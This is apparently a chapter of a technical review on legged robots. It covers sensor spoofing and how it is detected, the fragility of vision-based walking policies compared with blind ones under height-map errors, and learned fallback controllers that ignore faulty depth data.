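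A second sensor helps most if it works on a different physical principle, since sound that disturbs one gyroscope could disturb an identical one beside it. Tharayil, Farshteindiker and colleagues (2019), in *Sensor Defense In-Software (SDI)*, compared phone gyroscopes with magnetometers, which measure the Earth's magnetic field. When a phone turns, both readings should change by matching amounts. Sound doesn't affect the magnetometer, and magnets don't affect the gyroscope, so an attack on either makes them disagree. A check on one sensor alone can detect wild readings but not a replay of the sensor's earlier readings. But a check that compares two sensors has to tolerate the noise of both, and on a legged robot the motors' magnetic fields would add more.

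Nagata and colleagues compare the motion calculated from LiDAR with the motion calculated from inertial sensors. When the two differ too much, their software stops using the LiDAR and relies on the inertial sensors until the attack ends. In simulation, 96 per cent of its alarms were correct and it detected 97 per cent of the attacks. But the method depends on the inertial sensors being right. If someone disturbed those instead, the software could discard good LiDAR data and rely on false inertial data. A legged robot could calculate a third estimate of its motion from its joint angles, provided its feet weren't slipping.

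### Why slow errors escape detection

Checks of this kind usually predict the next reading from a model of the robot's motion and raise an alarm if the actual reading is too different. For a single reading of the robot's lean, a common test calculates

score = (measured lean − predicted lean)² / σ²

where σ is the typical size of the difference in normal operation. Suppose σ is 1° and the engineers accept false alarms on 5 per cent of readings. The alarm then sounds when the difference exceeds about 2°. If an attacker adds a constant error of 1° to the measurement, the chance of an alarm on any one reading rises only from 5 to 17 per cent.

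Averaging the readings can't always separate an attack from natural errors, because the errors of a walking robot's state estimator aren't independent. A slipping foot or a gyroscope bias can push many readings in the same direction, so the average of a natural error can look just like the average of an attack. If the errors were independent, their average over 25 readings, or half a second, would typically be only 0.2°, and an extra 1° would stand out clearly. Lowering the detection threshold would catch smaller attacks, but more ordinary slips would also trigger false alarms.

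If a legged robot responds to a false alarm with an emergency stop in mid-stride, Sabouri warns, the stop can cause a fall. At 50 checks a second, a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent per check means 2.5 false alarms every second. The survey also reports that standard tests with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent caught only 35 to 75 per cent of replayed signals in typical robotic settings.

A slow error is also harder to detect if the prediction starts from the robot's last estimate. Suppose the false lean grows by 3° over a minute, or 0.001° per control step. Once the estimator accepts one step, the next prediction includes it, so the check measures only the newest change and never the total error. To catch the error, the software needs a reference that the attack can't shift, such as the accelerometer's long-term measurement of gravity.

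Some estimators also keep recalculating the gyroscope's bias, so they might gradually correct for a steady false rotation by subtracting it. When the interference stopped, they would still be subtracting it, and the estimated lean would become wrong in the opposite direction until they adjusted.

The errors that are hardest to detect are probably less dangerous than well-timed ones, which have to change faster. The 3° wave that toppled the rod changes the reported lean by 6° in 0.7 seconds, and the readings of an undisturbed gyroscope on the rod would not account for that change. Even with random noise as large as in Rudin and colleagues' training, the gyroscope's accumulated error over that time would typically be less than 1°, so a check that adds up its readings and compares the total with the change in reported lean should detect the attack. If the attacker has also disturbed the gyroscope,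 the false rotation can match the false lean, and only the legs or another sensor can reveal the error.

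## Is a robot that uses vision more fragile than a blind one?

Cameras and LiDAR let a robot climb steps that stop a blind one, but their readings can be wrong by a metre. Whether this makes the robot more fragile depends on the terrain, the policy's training and what counts as a failure. In one set of simulations, a blind humanoid reached more of its goals than one with a height map, even when the map was correct. However, a policy trained with bad maps nearly matched the blind humanoid.

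### What vision adds

Miki and colleagues tested ANYmal on wooden steps between 12 and 36.5 cm high, with ten five-second tries at each height. Their perceptive policy reliably climbed steps of up to 30.5 cm. A blind policy began to fail at 20 cm because its front legs kept getting stuck, and even when they got over the step, the hind legs often didn't follow. The perceptive policy lifted the front feet before they touched the step and leaned the body forward so that the hind legs could swing over. On an obstacle course, the blind robot got stuck three times, and the experimenters had to lift and push it.

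The perceptive robot also walked at 1.2 m/s on flat ground, twice as fast as the blind one, and turned five times as fast. Vision may not account for all of the difference, because the blind policy came from an earlier project and had learned to follow commands that specified direction but not speed. But a blind robot can't detect that the ground ahead is flat, so it may have to walk cautiously everywhere.

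*Legged Locomotion in Challenging Terrains using Egocentric Vision* (Agarwal, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) made a cleaner comparison on the Unitree A1, which stands about 40 cm tall. The blind policy had the same amount of training as the others, but with every ground height set to zero. The researchers also trained a policy on a height map with large errors, much as Miki and colleagues had done. One design with vision was a single network, and the other was a walking network that received its terrain estimate from a separate network. The table gives the average number of seconds before a fall in simulation.

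| Terrain | Vision, single network | Vision, separate networks | Noisy height map | Blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 85.7 | 89.0 | 70.3 | 67.1 |
| Stairs | 90.5 | 70.0 | 15.8 | 39.2 |
| Separate obstacles | 57.5 | 85.2 | 59.3 | 66.3 |
| Stepping stones | 41.3 | 34.3 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

With vision, the robot lasted roughly twice as long as the blind policy on stairs and at least 13 times as long on stepping stones. But on separate obstacles, the single network with vision fell sooner than the blind policy.

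The policy with the noisy map lasted less than half as long on stairs as the blind policy. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to how it learned, which was by copying a teacher that always had a perfect map and never needed to feel for a step. The blind policy had to learn to do that by trial and error. The ANYmal policy also learned by copying a teacher, yet it copes with bad maps. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that its built-in stepping motion made the copying easier.

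On the real A1, the policies with vision completed every run on stairs and gaps and 94 per cent of runs on stepping stones. The blind policy failed every run on gaps and stepping stones and never reached the top of the stairs. It got down the stairs every time, but only by dropping onto each step and catching itself. One of its hind legs came off at the hip during these trials, so a policy can succeed in every run with a gait that damages the robot.

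Vision also helps two-legged robots. In the simulations of *No More Blind Spots* (2025), collisions ended as many as 60 per cent of a blind biped's runs on the hardest field of blocks. When the robot had a depth camera, collisions ended fewer than 20 per cent of its runs on every terrain, and it used less energy.

Bank, Cordes and colleagues (2026), in *A Hybrid Autoencoder for Robust Heightmap Generation*, report that a simulated humanoid's falls decreased by 70.1 per cent when they replaced a blind setup with one that used a height map. However, they also changed the reward to encourage both feet to spend equal time in the air and to penalize sliding feet more heavily. Either reward change could reduce falls on its own, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from vision.

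### When the height map gets worse

Ren, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *VB-Com*, trained a perceptive policy and a blind policy for humanoids, using the same rewards, as the two halves of a controller that switches between them. They also tested each half by itself in simulation. The robot had to reach eight goals in a row, each behind a gap up to 0.8 m wide, a hurdle up to 0.4 m high or an obstacle taller than the robot could step over. They made the height map worse in four ways:

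- They added random noise to the heights.
- They replaced a strip of the map with random values, spreading along the direction of travel.
- They did the same from the side.
- They moved the whole map up or down.

A noise level of 100 per cent turned the map into random numbers. The perceptive policy had trained with only a tenth of the maximum random noise and with delays of up to half a second. Ren and colleagues also trained another perceptive policy on the kinds of error they used in the tests.

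| Policy | Noise in the map | Goals reached | Runs ended by failure | Time steps with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptive | 0% | 73.6% | 42% | 1.4% |
| Perceptive | 30% | 72.8% | 43% | 2.5% |
| Perceptive | 70% | 55.4% | 67% | 6.1% |
| Perceptive | 100% | 48.7% | 69% | 6.9% |
| Perceptive, trained on the noise | 100% | 80.5% | 32% | 3.5% |
| Blind | No map | 83.8% | 33% | 2.6% |

The ordinary perceptive policy reached a third fewer goals as the map got worse. With a useless map, the noise-trained policy came within about three percentage points of the blind one, which suggests that much of the ordinary policy's weakness comes from its training rather than from having a map. The noise-trained policy reacted to obstacles after touching them, much as a blind policy does. But it learned more slowly than the other two and never reached the most difficult terrain in training. Its result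 with a correct map is missing, so we don't know whether training with noise reduced the benefit of vision.

The errors that partly damage the map resemble some natural failures, such as drift in the robot's estimated height or a blocked view. But none of the four kinds of error reproduces the false pit that a mirror-like floor produces, and nobody searched for the most harmful errors.

### Why a correct map wasn't enough

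Ren and colleagues attribute the perceptive policy's poor result with a correct map to difficult terrain and the map's short range. The map reached 0.85 m ahead, only 5 cm more than the width of the widest gap. If we measure from the middle of the body, the far edge of such a gap enters the map when the robot is 5 cm from the near edge. At its average speed of 0.73 m/s, the robot covers that distance in 0.07 seconds, and by then its leading foot is probably already over the gap.

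But the blind policy had no view at all, so the short range can't explain why it did better. The more likely reason is that a blind robot keeps bumping into things and missing the ground in training, so it learns to recover. The blind policy learned to take a longer step when a foot found no ground, and to reach out with its hands to feel for obstacles. The perceptive policy had fewer such accidents to learn from. The longer step works only if there is ground where the foot comes down.

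The test may also have suited the blind policy. It had trained on this small set of terrains, so it could learn to expect a gap, a hurdle or an obstacle. Its commands included the directions to the next two goals, which change when the robot reaches a goal, and this may have given it a hint about when to expect the next obstacle. A blind robot on an unfamiliar building site would have no such hints. The perceptive policy's score also varied by about five percentage points over three repetitions of the test, so its ten-point deficit with a correct map is less certain than its 35-point deficit with a useless one.

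With a correct map, the perceptive robot was in collision for 1.4 per cent of the time steps, compared with 2.6 per cent for the blind one. When Ren and colleagues tried both policies on a real Unitree G1, the blind policy bumped into a stationary obstacle that it could have avoided with a map. The perceptive policy avoided that obstacle but hit another that appeared too suddenly for the map to include it, and couldn't get around it until the map was updated.

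Collisions matter in a room with people or fragile equipment, though they may not on rubble. In simulation, the perceptive robot had lost its advantage in avoiding collisions by the time noise rose to 30 per cent, although it still reached almost as many goals as before. A test that counted only goals would not have shown this early effect.

### One wrong distance out of eleven

A much simpler policy shows how a single depth reading can make a robot fall. *Learning Perceptual Locomotion on Uneven Terrains using Sparse Visual Observations* (Acero, Yuan and Li, 2021) gave a simulated ANYmal just 11 distances to the ground, measured along a fan of rays. The first ray points straight down and each ray after it points 6° further forward than the one before, so the final ray is 60° from vertical. From half a metre up, the first seven rays meet flat ground within about 36 cm, and the other four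 meet it 45 to 87 cm ahead.

The researchers then set some of the distances to 10 cm, the shortest that the policy could receive. They describe this as removing a ray, but it gives the policy a false reading of something almost touching the sensor. When they did this to one of the four far rays, success rates changed by no more than 5 per cent. With all four wrong, the robot completed only 40 to 55 per cent of its runs on stairs, compared with more than 90 per cent normally. With even one of the seven near rays wrong, it failed on every terrain. If that included flat ground, where it normally succeeded every time, a single bad reading made it fail where it didn't need vision.

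Errors in the far rays did less harm than errors in the near rays, even though they were larger, because they affected ground that the feet would not reach for some time. On flat ground, setting a near ray to 10 cm makes it wrong by 40 to 52 cm, while the same change makes a far ray wrong by 57 to 90 cm.

Acero and colleagues attribute the failures to the policy's lack of memory, since it reacts only to current readings and can't fall back on earlier ones. Results in *REAL* (2026) support the idea that memory helps. When something blocked the robot's view one metre before an obstacle, standard policies failed immediately. A policy that also used a history of body and joint readings got much further, though its movements were unsteady.

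However, memory may be only part of the explanation. Acero and colleagues trained their policy with perfect depth readings, so it had no chance to learn that one might be wrong. It still tolerated small random errors, succeeding in all 60 runs on stairs when the noise in each reading had a standard deviation of 7 cm. The success rate fell to 73 per cent at 11 cm and 52 per cent at 15 cm. A policy can therefore pass a noise test and still fail when one reading is stuck.

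Noise limits also differ from robot to robot. Bank and colleagues put the practical limit for their humanoid at a standard deviation of about 2 cm, which corresponds to an average error of 1.6 cm. Their height-map network has an average error of 2.2 cm and tends to turn the sharp edges of stairs into slopes. They trained the walking policy on true heights with added noise, so they have yet to show how well the robot walks with the network's maps.

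The ANYmal policy of Miki and colleagues is much less fragile than that of Acero and colleagues. Miki and colleagues covered the robot's sensors, which filled the policy's height inputs with random numbers, and had the robot climb up and down two stairs. It hit the first riser, adjusted its gait and climbed on. On the way down, it landed hard on its front feet but kept its balance. With the sensors uncovered, the robot had climbed without touching a riser. It therefore lost the benefit of vision when the sensors were covered, but it didn't fall, although two stairs are a fairly mild test.

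### Three fair comparisons, three answers

We can compare vision-based and blind policies on the same terrain, on the hardest terrain each can manage, or under errors of the same size. These comparisons are all fair, but they measure different things.

Results on gaps conflict. The blind A1 did very badly on them, but the blind humanoid of Ren and colleagues reached more goals than its perceptive counterpart on a course that included much wider gaps. Researchers also disagree about which terrains require vision. *CAP* (2026), which also trains a humanoid for unreliable depth sensing, includes platforms, gaps and hurdles. On these terrains, it limits simulated complete loss of the depth image to 5 per cent of training time so that the images remain usable. Whether a blind robot can cross a gap probably depends on its size, its ability to recover and how well it knows the course.

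On the hardest terrain that each policy can manage, a perceptive robot is more vulnerable than a blind one. People send it to places where a blind robot can't go, and it may fall there as soon as its vision fails. Suppose a robot crosses a gap 99 per cent of the time with a good map but always falls with a bad one, and the map is bad on one crossing in 20. It then falls on about 6 per cent of its crossings. A blind robot would have no falls at the gap because nobody would send it there, so it looks safer if we count only falls, even though it never crosses the gap.

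For the same reason, a robot that walks well with bad maps on easy ground may not do so on harder ground. Covering ANYmal's sensors on two stairs is weak evidence of what would happen if they failed on stepping stones, where the blind A1 lasted 2.5 seconds.

A comparison of blind and perceptive policies under errors of the same size has to specify which readings an adversary may change, because that choice could easily change which policy does better. If the adversary may change only the readings that both policies use, such as orientation and joint angles, the perceptive policy still has a correct map. That might help it detect a false lean, since the ground would seem to tilt the wrong way. If the adversary may change everything that each policy reads, the perceptive policy also receives false terrain heights.

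No published study appears to have run either test on a matched pair of walking policies. Shi and colleagues attacked both of their ANYmal policies, but gave false readings only to the perceptive one. Ren and colleagues' comparison isn't equal either, because map errors can't affect the blind policy, which doesn't use the map.

### Does a blind policy have less to attack?

It seems like common sense that a blind policy must be safer, because it has fewer inputs to attack. This reasoning is sound for a single policy. An adversary that can alter both the height map and the orientation can always leave the map alone, so its best attack is at least as damaging as the best attack on orientation alone.

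The argument doesn't hold when we compare two different policies, because they can have different strengths. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a blind policy earns a reward of 80 normally and 60 when an adversary alters its body readings. On the same terrain, a perceptive policy earns 100 normally, 70 under the same attack, and 65 when the adversary also alters the map. The perceptive policy loses 35 points and the blind one only 20, but the perceptive policy still earns more, even under the stronger attack. Whether it is more fragile depends on whether we measure fragility by the loss or by the final reward.

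Counting inputs also ignores how strongly the policy responds to each one. In the earlier example, changing any input by one unit moved a joint target by 0.1 radians. The perceptive ANYmal policy has 208 height samples and 133 other inputs. If it responds that strongly to the 133 others, an adversary who changes each of them by ε in the most damaging direction can move the joint target by 13.3ε radians. Altering the heights too raises this to 34.1ε if the policy responds equally strongly to them, but only to 15.4ε if it responds a tenth as strongly.

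However, a weak response to each height may not protect the robot enough, because the damage also depends on the size of the error, and height errors can be very large. A working state estimator is unlikely to be wrong by 45°, but a reflective floor can make a height wrong by a metre.

The most useful inputs for an attacker may be ones that a blind policy also has. *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an attack on simulated quadrupeds, including ANYmal, that learns where to concentrate its changes. It mainly altered the body's orientation and the readings from the front legs, in a pattern that repeated over time, perhaps in step with the robot's gait. An older attack spread its changes more evenly, so much of the perturbation went to less important inputs. This doesn't show how height samples would compare with orientation as a target,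 but a robot without a camera would still have the orientation and front-leg inputs.

Removing a sensor prevents an attacker from falsifying its readings, but it can also leave the policy with less information for regaining balance. The G1 humanoid in *Blind Dexterity* survived less often when its policy had no inertial sensor.

One good reason to remove inputs is that irrelevant ones can distract a policy. In *Watch Your Step*, Heyrman, Li and colleagues (2026) trained several humanoid policies with the same rewards and changed only the part of the height map that each one received. One policy received all 693 heights. Another received only 98, in two small patches around where a separate network expected the next two footsteps. They tested the policies in narrow corridors with tall walls, which had not appeared in training. The table gives the distance each policy covered as a share of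 the distance commanded, on ground with few footholds and on ground with steps.

| Heights that the policy receives | Few footholds | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Whole map | 42.7% | 93.8% |
| Patches around the next two footsteps | 74.2% | 85.6% |
| Area around the current feet | 36.0% | 86.5% |
| Area in the direction of travel | 42.5% | 73.5% |

The walls were not in the robot's way, but they changed many of the heights in the full map. The policy that received only patches around the next footsteps avoided most of these changes and did far better on ground with few footholds. The other two policies with reduced maps did no better than the one with the whole map, which did best on steps. Performance therefore depends on which heights the policy receives rather than how many. A policy that ignores the sides might also react too late to something approaching from there, but Heyrman and colleagues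 did not test this.

Extra inputs can worsen a policy's performance even when they are correct. In *Learning Terrain Aware Bipedal Locomotion via Reduced Dimensional Perceptual Representations* (2025), a biped's policy that received all 800 heights of a map did worse than a blind one. The paper suggests that the policy could not easily extract useful patterns from so many raw numbers. When a separate network first condensed the map into a few values, the policy did better than the blind one.

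No one appears to have published an attack that alters only a walking policy's height map or depth image, which is the test needed to measure how much an attacker gains from a robot's vision. The adversary in *Keep on Going* alters the height map along with other readings and the robot's actions, so its results don't isolate the effect of altering the map. The test with 11 rays by Acero and colleagues comes closest, but they chose the false value by hand and held it constant.

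Such an attack would also need a sensible limit on the errors, and capping the error in each height would not be enough. A 5 cm cap would exclude the 17 cm errors that a small forward drift can cause at the edges of stairs, while a 17 cm cap would also allow jagged surfaces that a depth sensor is unlikely to report. The adversary should instead be able to shift and tilt the map, hide parts of it and add false pits, within limits based on measurements of real maps. Comparing a perceptive policy's falls under this attack with a blind policy's falls under the same orientation and joint errors would separate the danger of having a camera from the dangers that every walking robot faces.

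## Can a controller learn when to ignore its depth sensor?

Ideally, a robot would use its height map when the map is right and walk blind when it is wrong. The second behaviour, proprioceptive fallback, requires a policy that can walk without the map and a way to decide when to do so. Focchi, Orsolino and colleagues (2018), in *Heuristic Planning for Rough Terrain Locomotion in Presence of External Disturbances*, designed both by hand. Their layered controller for HyQ, an 85 kg quadruped, kept blind reflexes always active and used vision for more ambitious planning only when the map was good enough. Newer controllers learn in simulation both how to walk without the map and when to do so.

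### A memory that corrects the map

The perceptive ANYmal policy of Miki and colleagues doesn't switch between a seeing mode and a blind one. It has a component called a belief encoder, which combines the map with the body's readings at every control step:

1. A small network condenses the 52 heights around each foot into 24 numbers, which makes 96 terrain features for the four feet.
2. A recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, combines these features with the body readings.
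3. Another network uses the result to compute 96 gate values between 0 and 1, one for each terrain feature.
4. The encoder multiplies each terrain feature by its gate value and adds the products to its own estimate of the terrain.

The last step can be written as

belief = g(m) + α × terrain features

where m is the output of the recurrent network, g(m) is the estimate computed from it, and α stands for the gate values. When α is close to 1, details of the current map reach the policy directly. When α is close to 0, the policy works from the estimate alone.

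The encoder receives no labels showing which maps are bad. In training, the student copies its teacher and also reconstructs the true ground heights from its belief. The reconstruction task encourages the memory to store a corrected version of the terrain. The map errors start at zero and grow during training. The simulator can also change the map's quality mid-run, so the student trains on runs where a good map goes bad as well as runs that start with a bad one.

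Because the student learns to reconstruct the heights, researchers can compare its estimate with the map while the robot walks. When ANYmal stepped onto the foam block that looked solid, the estimate at first agreed with the map. It dropped soon after the foot sank into the foam and stayed low after the foot lifted off. With the clear acrylic block, the estimate showed flat ground until the robot touched the block, then rose.

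Miki and colleagues tested the gate's contribution by training students with and without it, and with and without a memory. They measured how far each student's actions were from the teacher's on ten types of terrain. On average, the gate reduced the difference by about 12 per cent when the map errors were small, but by only about 4 per cent when they were large. The students without a memory could not reconstruct hidden quantities such as friction. So the gate mainly helps the policy use a good map, while the policy's tolerance of bad maps seems to come from the memory and the training noise.

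The gate also doesn't completely block the map. The recurrent network reads the terrain features in step 2, before the gate acts on them, so a false map can affect the estimate even when every gate value is zero. Training should weaken this effect for the kinds of error it includes, but it doesn't guarantee this for other kinds.

### Switching to a second policy

VB-Com, the humanoid controller of Ren and colleagues, uses a separate blind policy as its fallback, which doesn't receive the map. Two additional networks, called return estimators, determine which policy is in control. One predicts the future reward if the perceptive policy takes over, and the other predicts it for the blind policy. Their only input is the recent history of the robot's own body readings, so a false map can't directly change their predictions.

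The perceptive policy stays in control as long as two conditions hold:

- Its predicted reward is higher than the blind policy's.
- The latest prediction is above a threshold, which equals the average of the blind policy's predictions over the last five steps, minus a constant α.

If either condition fails, the blind policy takes over. The first condition would be enough if the predictions were perfect. But when the robot hits something, both predictions drop sharply, and their errors are large enough that the blind policy's prediction may not be the higher one. The threshold solves this problem because the drop itself triggers the switch to the blind policy.

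With α at 0.5, the robot reached 85.8 per cent of its goals in simulation. With α at 2.0, which requires a much bigger drop before the switch, it reached 77.1 per cent. Without the threshold, it reached only 48.5 per cent, almost the same as the perceptive policy alone with a useless map (48.7 per cent). Ren and colleagues don't state how bad the map was in this test, but the close match suggests that it was useless and that the first condition hardly ever triggered a switch.

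The controller also has to run each policy for long enough. Recovering from a missed step takes a sequence of movements, and switching back too early interrupts it. The estimators therefore predict reward over a fixed switching period. The robot reached 81.9 per cent of its goals with a period of 50 control steps, 69.9 per cent with five and 59.6 per cent with one. The controller never switches while the joints are moving fast, because an abrupt change could be dangerous, but this precaution may delay the switch to the blind policy when the robot is already thrashing.

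The full controller did about equally well at every level of map noise:

| Noise in the map | Goals reached | Time steps with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.1% | 1.5% |
| 30% | 82.2% | 2.1% |
| 70% | 82.5% | 2.1% |
| 100% | 84.8% | 2.6% |

These scores compare well with the perceptive policy's, but the blind policy alone reached 83.8 per cent, so adding vision didn't help the robot reach more goals. Vision reduced collisions when the map was good, but this advantage disappeared as the map got worse.

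The controller switches to the blind policy only after something has gone wrong, because the body readings don't change until then. In a simulated run with a useless map, the predictions stayed high until the robot hit an obstacle, then dropped within a few control steps. A real Unitree G1 likewise bumped into a person who moved quickly into its path, then switched to the blind policy and found its way around. Once the robot is steady, the perceptive policy takes over again even if the map is still wrong, so the robot may hit the next obstacle too. When the researchers set every height in a real humanoid's map to zero, the robot ran into two hurdles in a row and recovered both times.

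A late switch matters more at a gap, because the foot is already below the edge when the robot first detects the problem. A real humanoid recovered from a missed step over a gap by taking the longer step that the blind policy had learned, but this works only if there is ground within reach. In simulation, Ren and colleagues found that the full controller did better on gaps than a single policy trained on noisy maps, though the single policy did better on hurdles. They attribute the full controller's advantage on gaps to a quicker response.

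### A gate on the camera

Wang and colleagues' PROOF controller checks the depth images for signs of failure, so it can respond before the robot touches anything. The researchers trained it in two stages for the Unitree Go2.

Training began with a teacher that received a correct map of 162 ground heights. One network condensed the map into 64 numbers, and another condensed the last ten frames of body readings into 64 more. At the start of each run on rough ground, slopes or stairs, the simulator had a 40 per cent chance of replacing all 64 map numbers with zeros. The teacher learned by trial and error, so it had to learn to walk both with the map and without it. The simulator never hid the map on gaps, beams and high platforms, where walking blind was unlikely to work.

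The student then learned to copy the teacher using depth images instead of the map. Its recurrent network estimates the teacher's 64 map numbers from the images and the body readings. During training, the simulator corrupted the images in bursts. In 60 per cent of bursts it blanked out the whole image, in 20 per cent it added heavy random noise, and in the rest it added large rectangles of false depth. During each burst it also hid the map from the teacher, so that the student could copy how the teacher walked without it.

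Another part of the student predicts how wrong its estimate is likely to be. For each of the 64 numbers, it outputs a variance v, and training reduces this loss (apart from a constant factor):

loss = (true number − estimate)² / v + ln v

The loss is lowest when v equals the typical squared error. Suppose the squared error is usually 0.04. With v at 0.04, the loss is 1 + ln 0.04, or about −2.2. When the image becomes unclear and the squared error rises to 1, the loss is about 21.8 if v stays at 0.04, but only 1 if v also rises to 1. The student therefore learns to predict a large variance when it can't tell what the ground looks like.

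The variance can be large even when the images are correct. When the simulated robot jumped over a gap, the variance rose sharply in mid-air because the edge of the gap had left the camera's view. The variance can also be small when the camera has failed. Wang and colleagues set the 64 target numbers to zero during bursts, so a student that recognizes a familiar kind of burst can predict zero with confidence. A simple limit on the variance would therefore be a poor test of whether to use the camera.

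A separate gate network controls whether the policy uses the depth sensor. It reads the 64 estimates, their variances and the condensed body readings, and outputs a score between 0 and 1. It is trained as a classifier on labelled examples of good and bad images, with a target of 0 during a burst and 1 otherwise. An open gate closes when the score falls below 0.5, and a closed gate reopens only when the score reaches 0.8. This gap keeps the gate from repeatedly opening and closing when the score hovers around one value. For example, if the scores are 0.9, 0.6, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.85, the gate closes at the third score and reopens at the fifth.

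This gate is always fully open or fully closed, unlike the one in ANYmal's belief encoder. When it closes, it replaces all 64 estimates with zeros. The teacher was trained only with complete map features or with zeros, so the network that chooses the actions would have had no training on features at half strength.

### Which part does most of the work?

Wang and colleagues tested the full system and two reduced versions in simulation, with stronger forms of the image errors used in training. They ran each version 100 times on each terrain at medium difficulty. The table gives the share of runs in which the robot crossed the terrain.

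| Terrain | No masking of the teacher | Masking, but no variance or gate | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough ground | 0% | 96% | 100% |
| Uphill | 0% | 79% | 99% |
| Downhill | 0% | 84% | 100% |
| Up stairs | 0% | 73% | 95% |
| Down stairs | 0% | 91% | 100% |

Average success over the five terrains rose from zero to 85 per cent with masking, and to 99 per cent when the variance and gate were added. Most of the benefit therefore comes from a teacher that has learned to walk blind. The variance and gate still cut the failure rate from about 15 per cent to 1 per cent, but the researchers removed them together, so we can't tell how much each contributes.

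A teacher that has never practised without a map has no sensible action to show when the simulator hides the map, and its student presumably learned those poor actions. The zeros in the first column therefore don't mean that every ordinary perceptive policy would fail under these conditions, but they are a reason not to add a gate to a policy that can't already walk blind.

The other two controllers also suggest that being able to walk without the depth sensor helps more than detecting when to ignore it, though both help. VB-Com's blind policy could reach as many goals as the combined system, and the gate in ANYmal's belief encoder made little difference when the map was very bad.

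### How well does the gate recognize a bad image?

The gate score fell below 0.5 in 97 per cent of the control steps affected by the kinds of image error used in training. For two new kinds, randomly angled stripes and ellipses that imitate reflections, the figure was 76 per cent. About a quarter of those steps would have passed a simple cut-off at 0.5. The rule for reopening should catch some of them, because a closed gate needs a score of 0.8 to open again. Wang and colleagues don't report how often the simulated robot fell under the new errors.

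False alarms were rare. With clean images on gaps and other parkour terrain, the score fell below 0.5 in 0.4 per cent of control steps. At 50 steps a second, that averages one false alarm every five seconds, although they may come in clusters. Most would do no harm on a flat floor, but a false alarm just before a jump might do some.

The researchers then tested a real Go2 on flat ground and on stairs with 15 cm risers. They covered the camera, shone a flashlight into it and waved a mirror in front of it. They also altered the images in software by blurring them over time, blanking them out or adding noise. For each of the six disturbances, they ran five trials at each of three commanded speeds (0, 0.5 and 1 m/s) on each surface, for a total of 180 trials.

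The robot failed in seven of the trials, always while moving on the stairs. Five failures came from the blurred images, two in five trials at 0.5 m/s and three in five trials at 1 m/s. The other two happened with the mirror at 0.5 m/s and the flashlight at 1 m/s. The robot stayed up in every trial with a covered camera, blank images or added noise.

These results are encouraging, but five trials per condition are too few to establish a low failure rate. A robot that fails 45 per cent of the time would still succeed in all five trials about one time in 20. A third of the trials were at zero speed, where the robot had little to do. In the 60 trials in which it was told to move on the stairs, it failed seven times, or about 12 per cent.

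The blur may be so harmful because it makes the images out of date without making them look strange, whereas a blank image is much easier to recognize as faulty. The software mixed each new image with the previous result, using a weight of 0.8. If that weight applied to the previous result, the information in each image was about four frames old on average. At ten frames a second, this is a delay of 0.4 seconds, during which a robot moving at 0.5 m/s covers 20 cm. The stairs were 30 cm deep, so each edge would appear two-thirds of a step from its true position. Wang and colleagues don't report whether the gate was open when the robot failed, so this explanation is a guess.

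### Using collisions to correct the map

Some errors can't be detected in the image. A glass wall can look like an open corridor on camera, and the robot can detect it only by touching it. *Coupling Vision and Proprioception for Navigation of Legged Robots* (Fu, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) used such contacts to correct the map that a Unitree A1 uses to plan its route, although the walking policy received no visual input.

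A collision detector, trained in simulation on the recent history of body readings and joint commands, ran ten times a second on the real robot, using the last 0.2 seconds of data. When it put the probability of a collision above 50 per cent, the software added an obstacle 9 cm wide and 3 cm deep to the map in front of the robot, and the planner searched for another route. With this correction, the robot got past a glass wall in all eight attempts. It never did with vision alone, because the planner kept sending it into the glass.

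In simulation, the researchers placed obstacles along the robot's route and left them out of the map. The collision detector raised the success rate from 68 to 74 per cent with two hidden obstacles, and from 24 to 39 per cent with eight. Even with the detector, the robot can get stuck or run out of time before it finds a way around an obstacle, because each collision reveals only a small piece of it.

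Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Resilient Legged Local Navigation*, trained a policy to react to such collisions without explicitly changing the map. The policy reads a map of the surroundings, joint torques, body accelerations and the heights around each foot, and sends velocity commands ten times a second to the walking policy of Miki and colleagues. In training, half of the obstacles and pits were missing from the map.

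For this task, the researchers trained the policy by trial and error rather than by ordinary teacher-student training. A teacher that sees every obstacle avoids them all, so it never shows the student how to bump into something and step aside. A second network, used only in training, received the correct map, and the researchers trained the policy's memory to resemble that network's internal features. Without this step, performance fell in every test. Masking the teacher, as Wang and colleagues did, is another way to solve the problem of a teacher that avoids every obstacle.

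The table shows how often simulated robots reached their target within 18 seconds. The second policy had the same design but was trained with every obstacle and pit visible. The planner was conventional and relied on its map.

| Hazards in the map | Trained with half hidden | Trained with all visible | Conventional planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| All obstacles | 93.7% | 93.3% | 100% |
| Half the obstacles | 92.0% | 54.0% | 61% |
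| No obstacles | 84.0% | 33.3% | 53% |
| All pits | 98.0% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Half the pits | 92.7% | 74.0% | 77% |
| No pits | 93.0% | 57.3% | 57% |

The conventional planner did slightly better than the new policy when the map was complete, but far worse when it was incomplete. All three used a walking policy that already had a belief encoder. A robust walking policy can keep a robot upright, but it won't stop the robot from pushing against an invisible wall if the navigation software keeps commanding it forward.

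Jin and colleagues also tested the policy on a real ANYmal. Even with no obstacles in its map, the robot reached its target by stepping sideways after it bumped into things. When one foot dropped into an invisible pit, the policy commanded a sideways movement that pulled the robot out, and it continued to its target. In simulation, the heights around the feet were particularly useful for pits, because a foot that is lower than the mapped ground is good evidence that the map is wrong.

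Collisions can reveal an obstacle that is missing from the robot's map, but not one that the map shows by mistake. Jin and colleagues note that their policy always avoids obstacles and pits in the map, so a false one could keep the robot from its target. If a shiny floor appears as a pit, the robot avoids it and never finds out that it is solid. Jin and colleagues suggest training a robot to explore such places carefully, and Miki and colleagues propose that a robot could probe uncertain ground with a foot.

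### When walking blind isn't safe

Ignoring the depth sensor works well on rough ground and ordinary stairs because a blind robot can usually cross them. It doesn't work at a wide gap, where the robot has to see the far edge to know where to land. For this reason, Wang and colleagues left gaps, beams and high platforms out of their tests with ruined images. They measured the real Go2's success at crossing gaps and climbing platforms only with undisturbed images.

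A robot that loses its depth data near a gap should usually stop. But the gate in PROOF changes only the policy's information about the ground, and VB-Com changes only the policy, so neither changes the commanded speed. The navigation software could use the same signal that triggers these changes to slow the robot down or keep it away from edges detected earlier.

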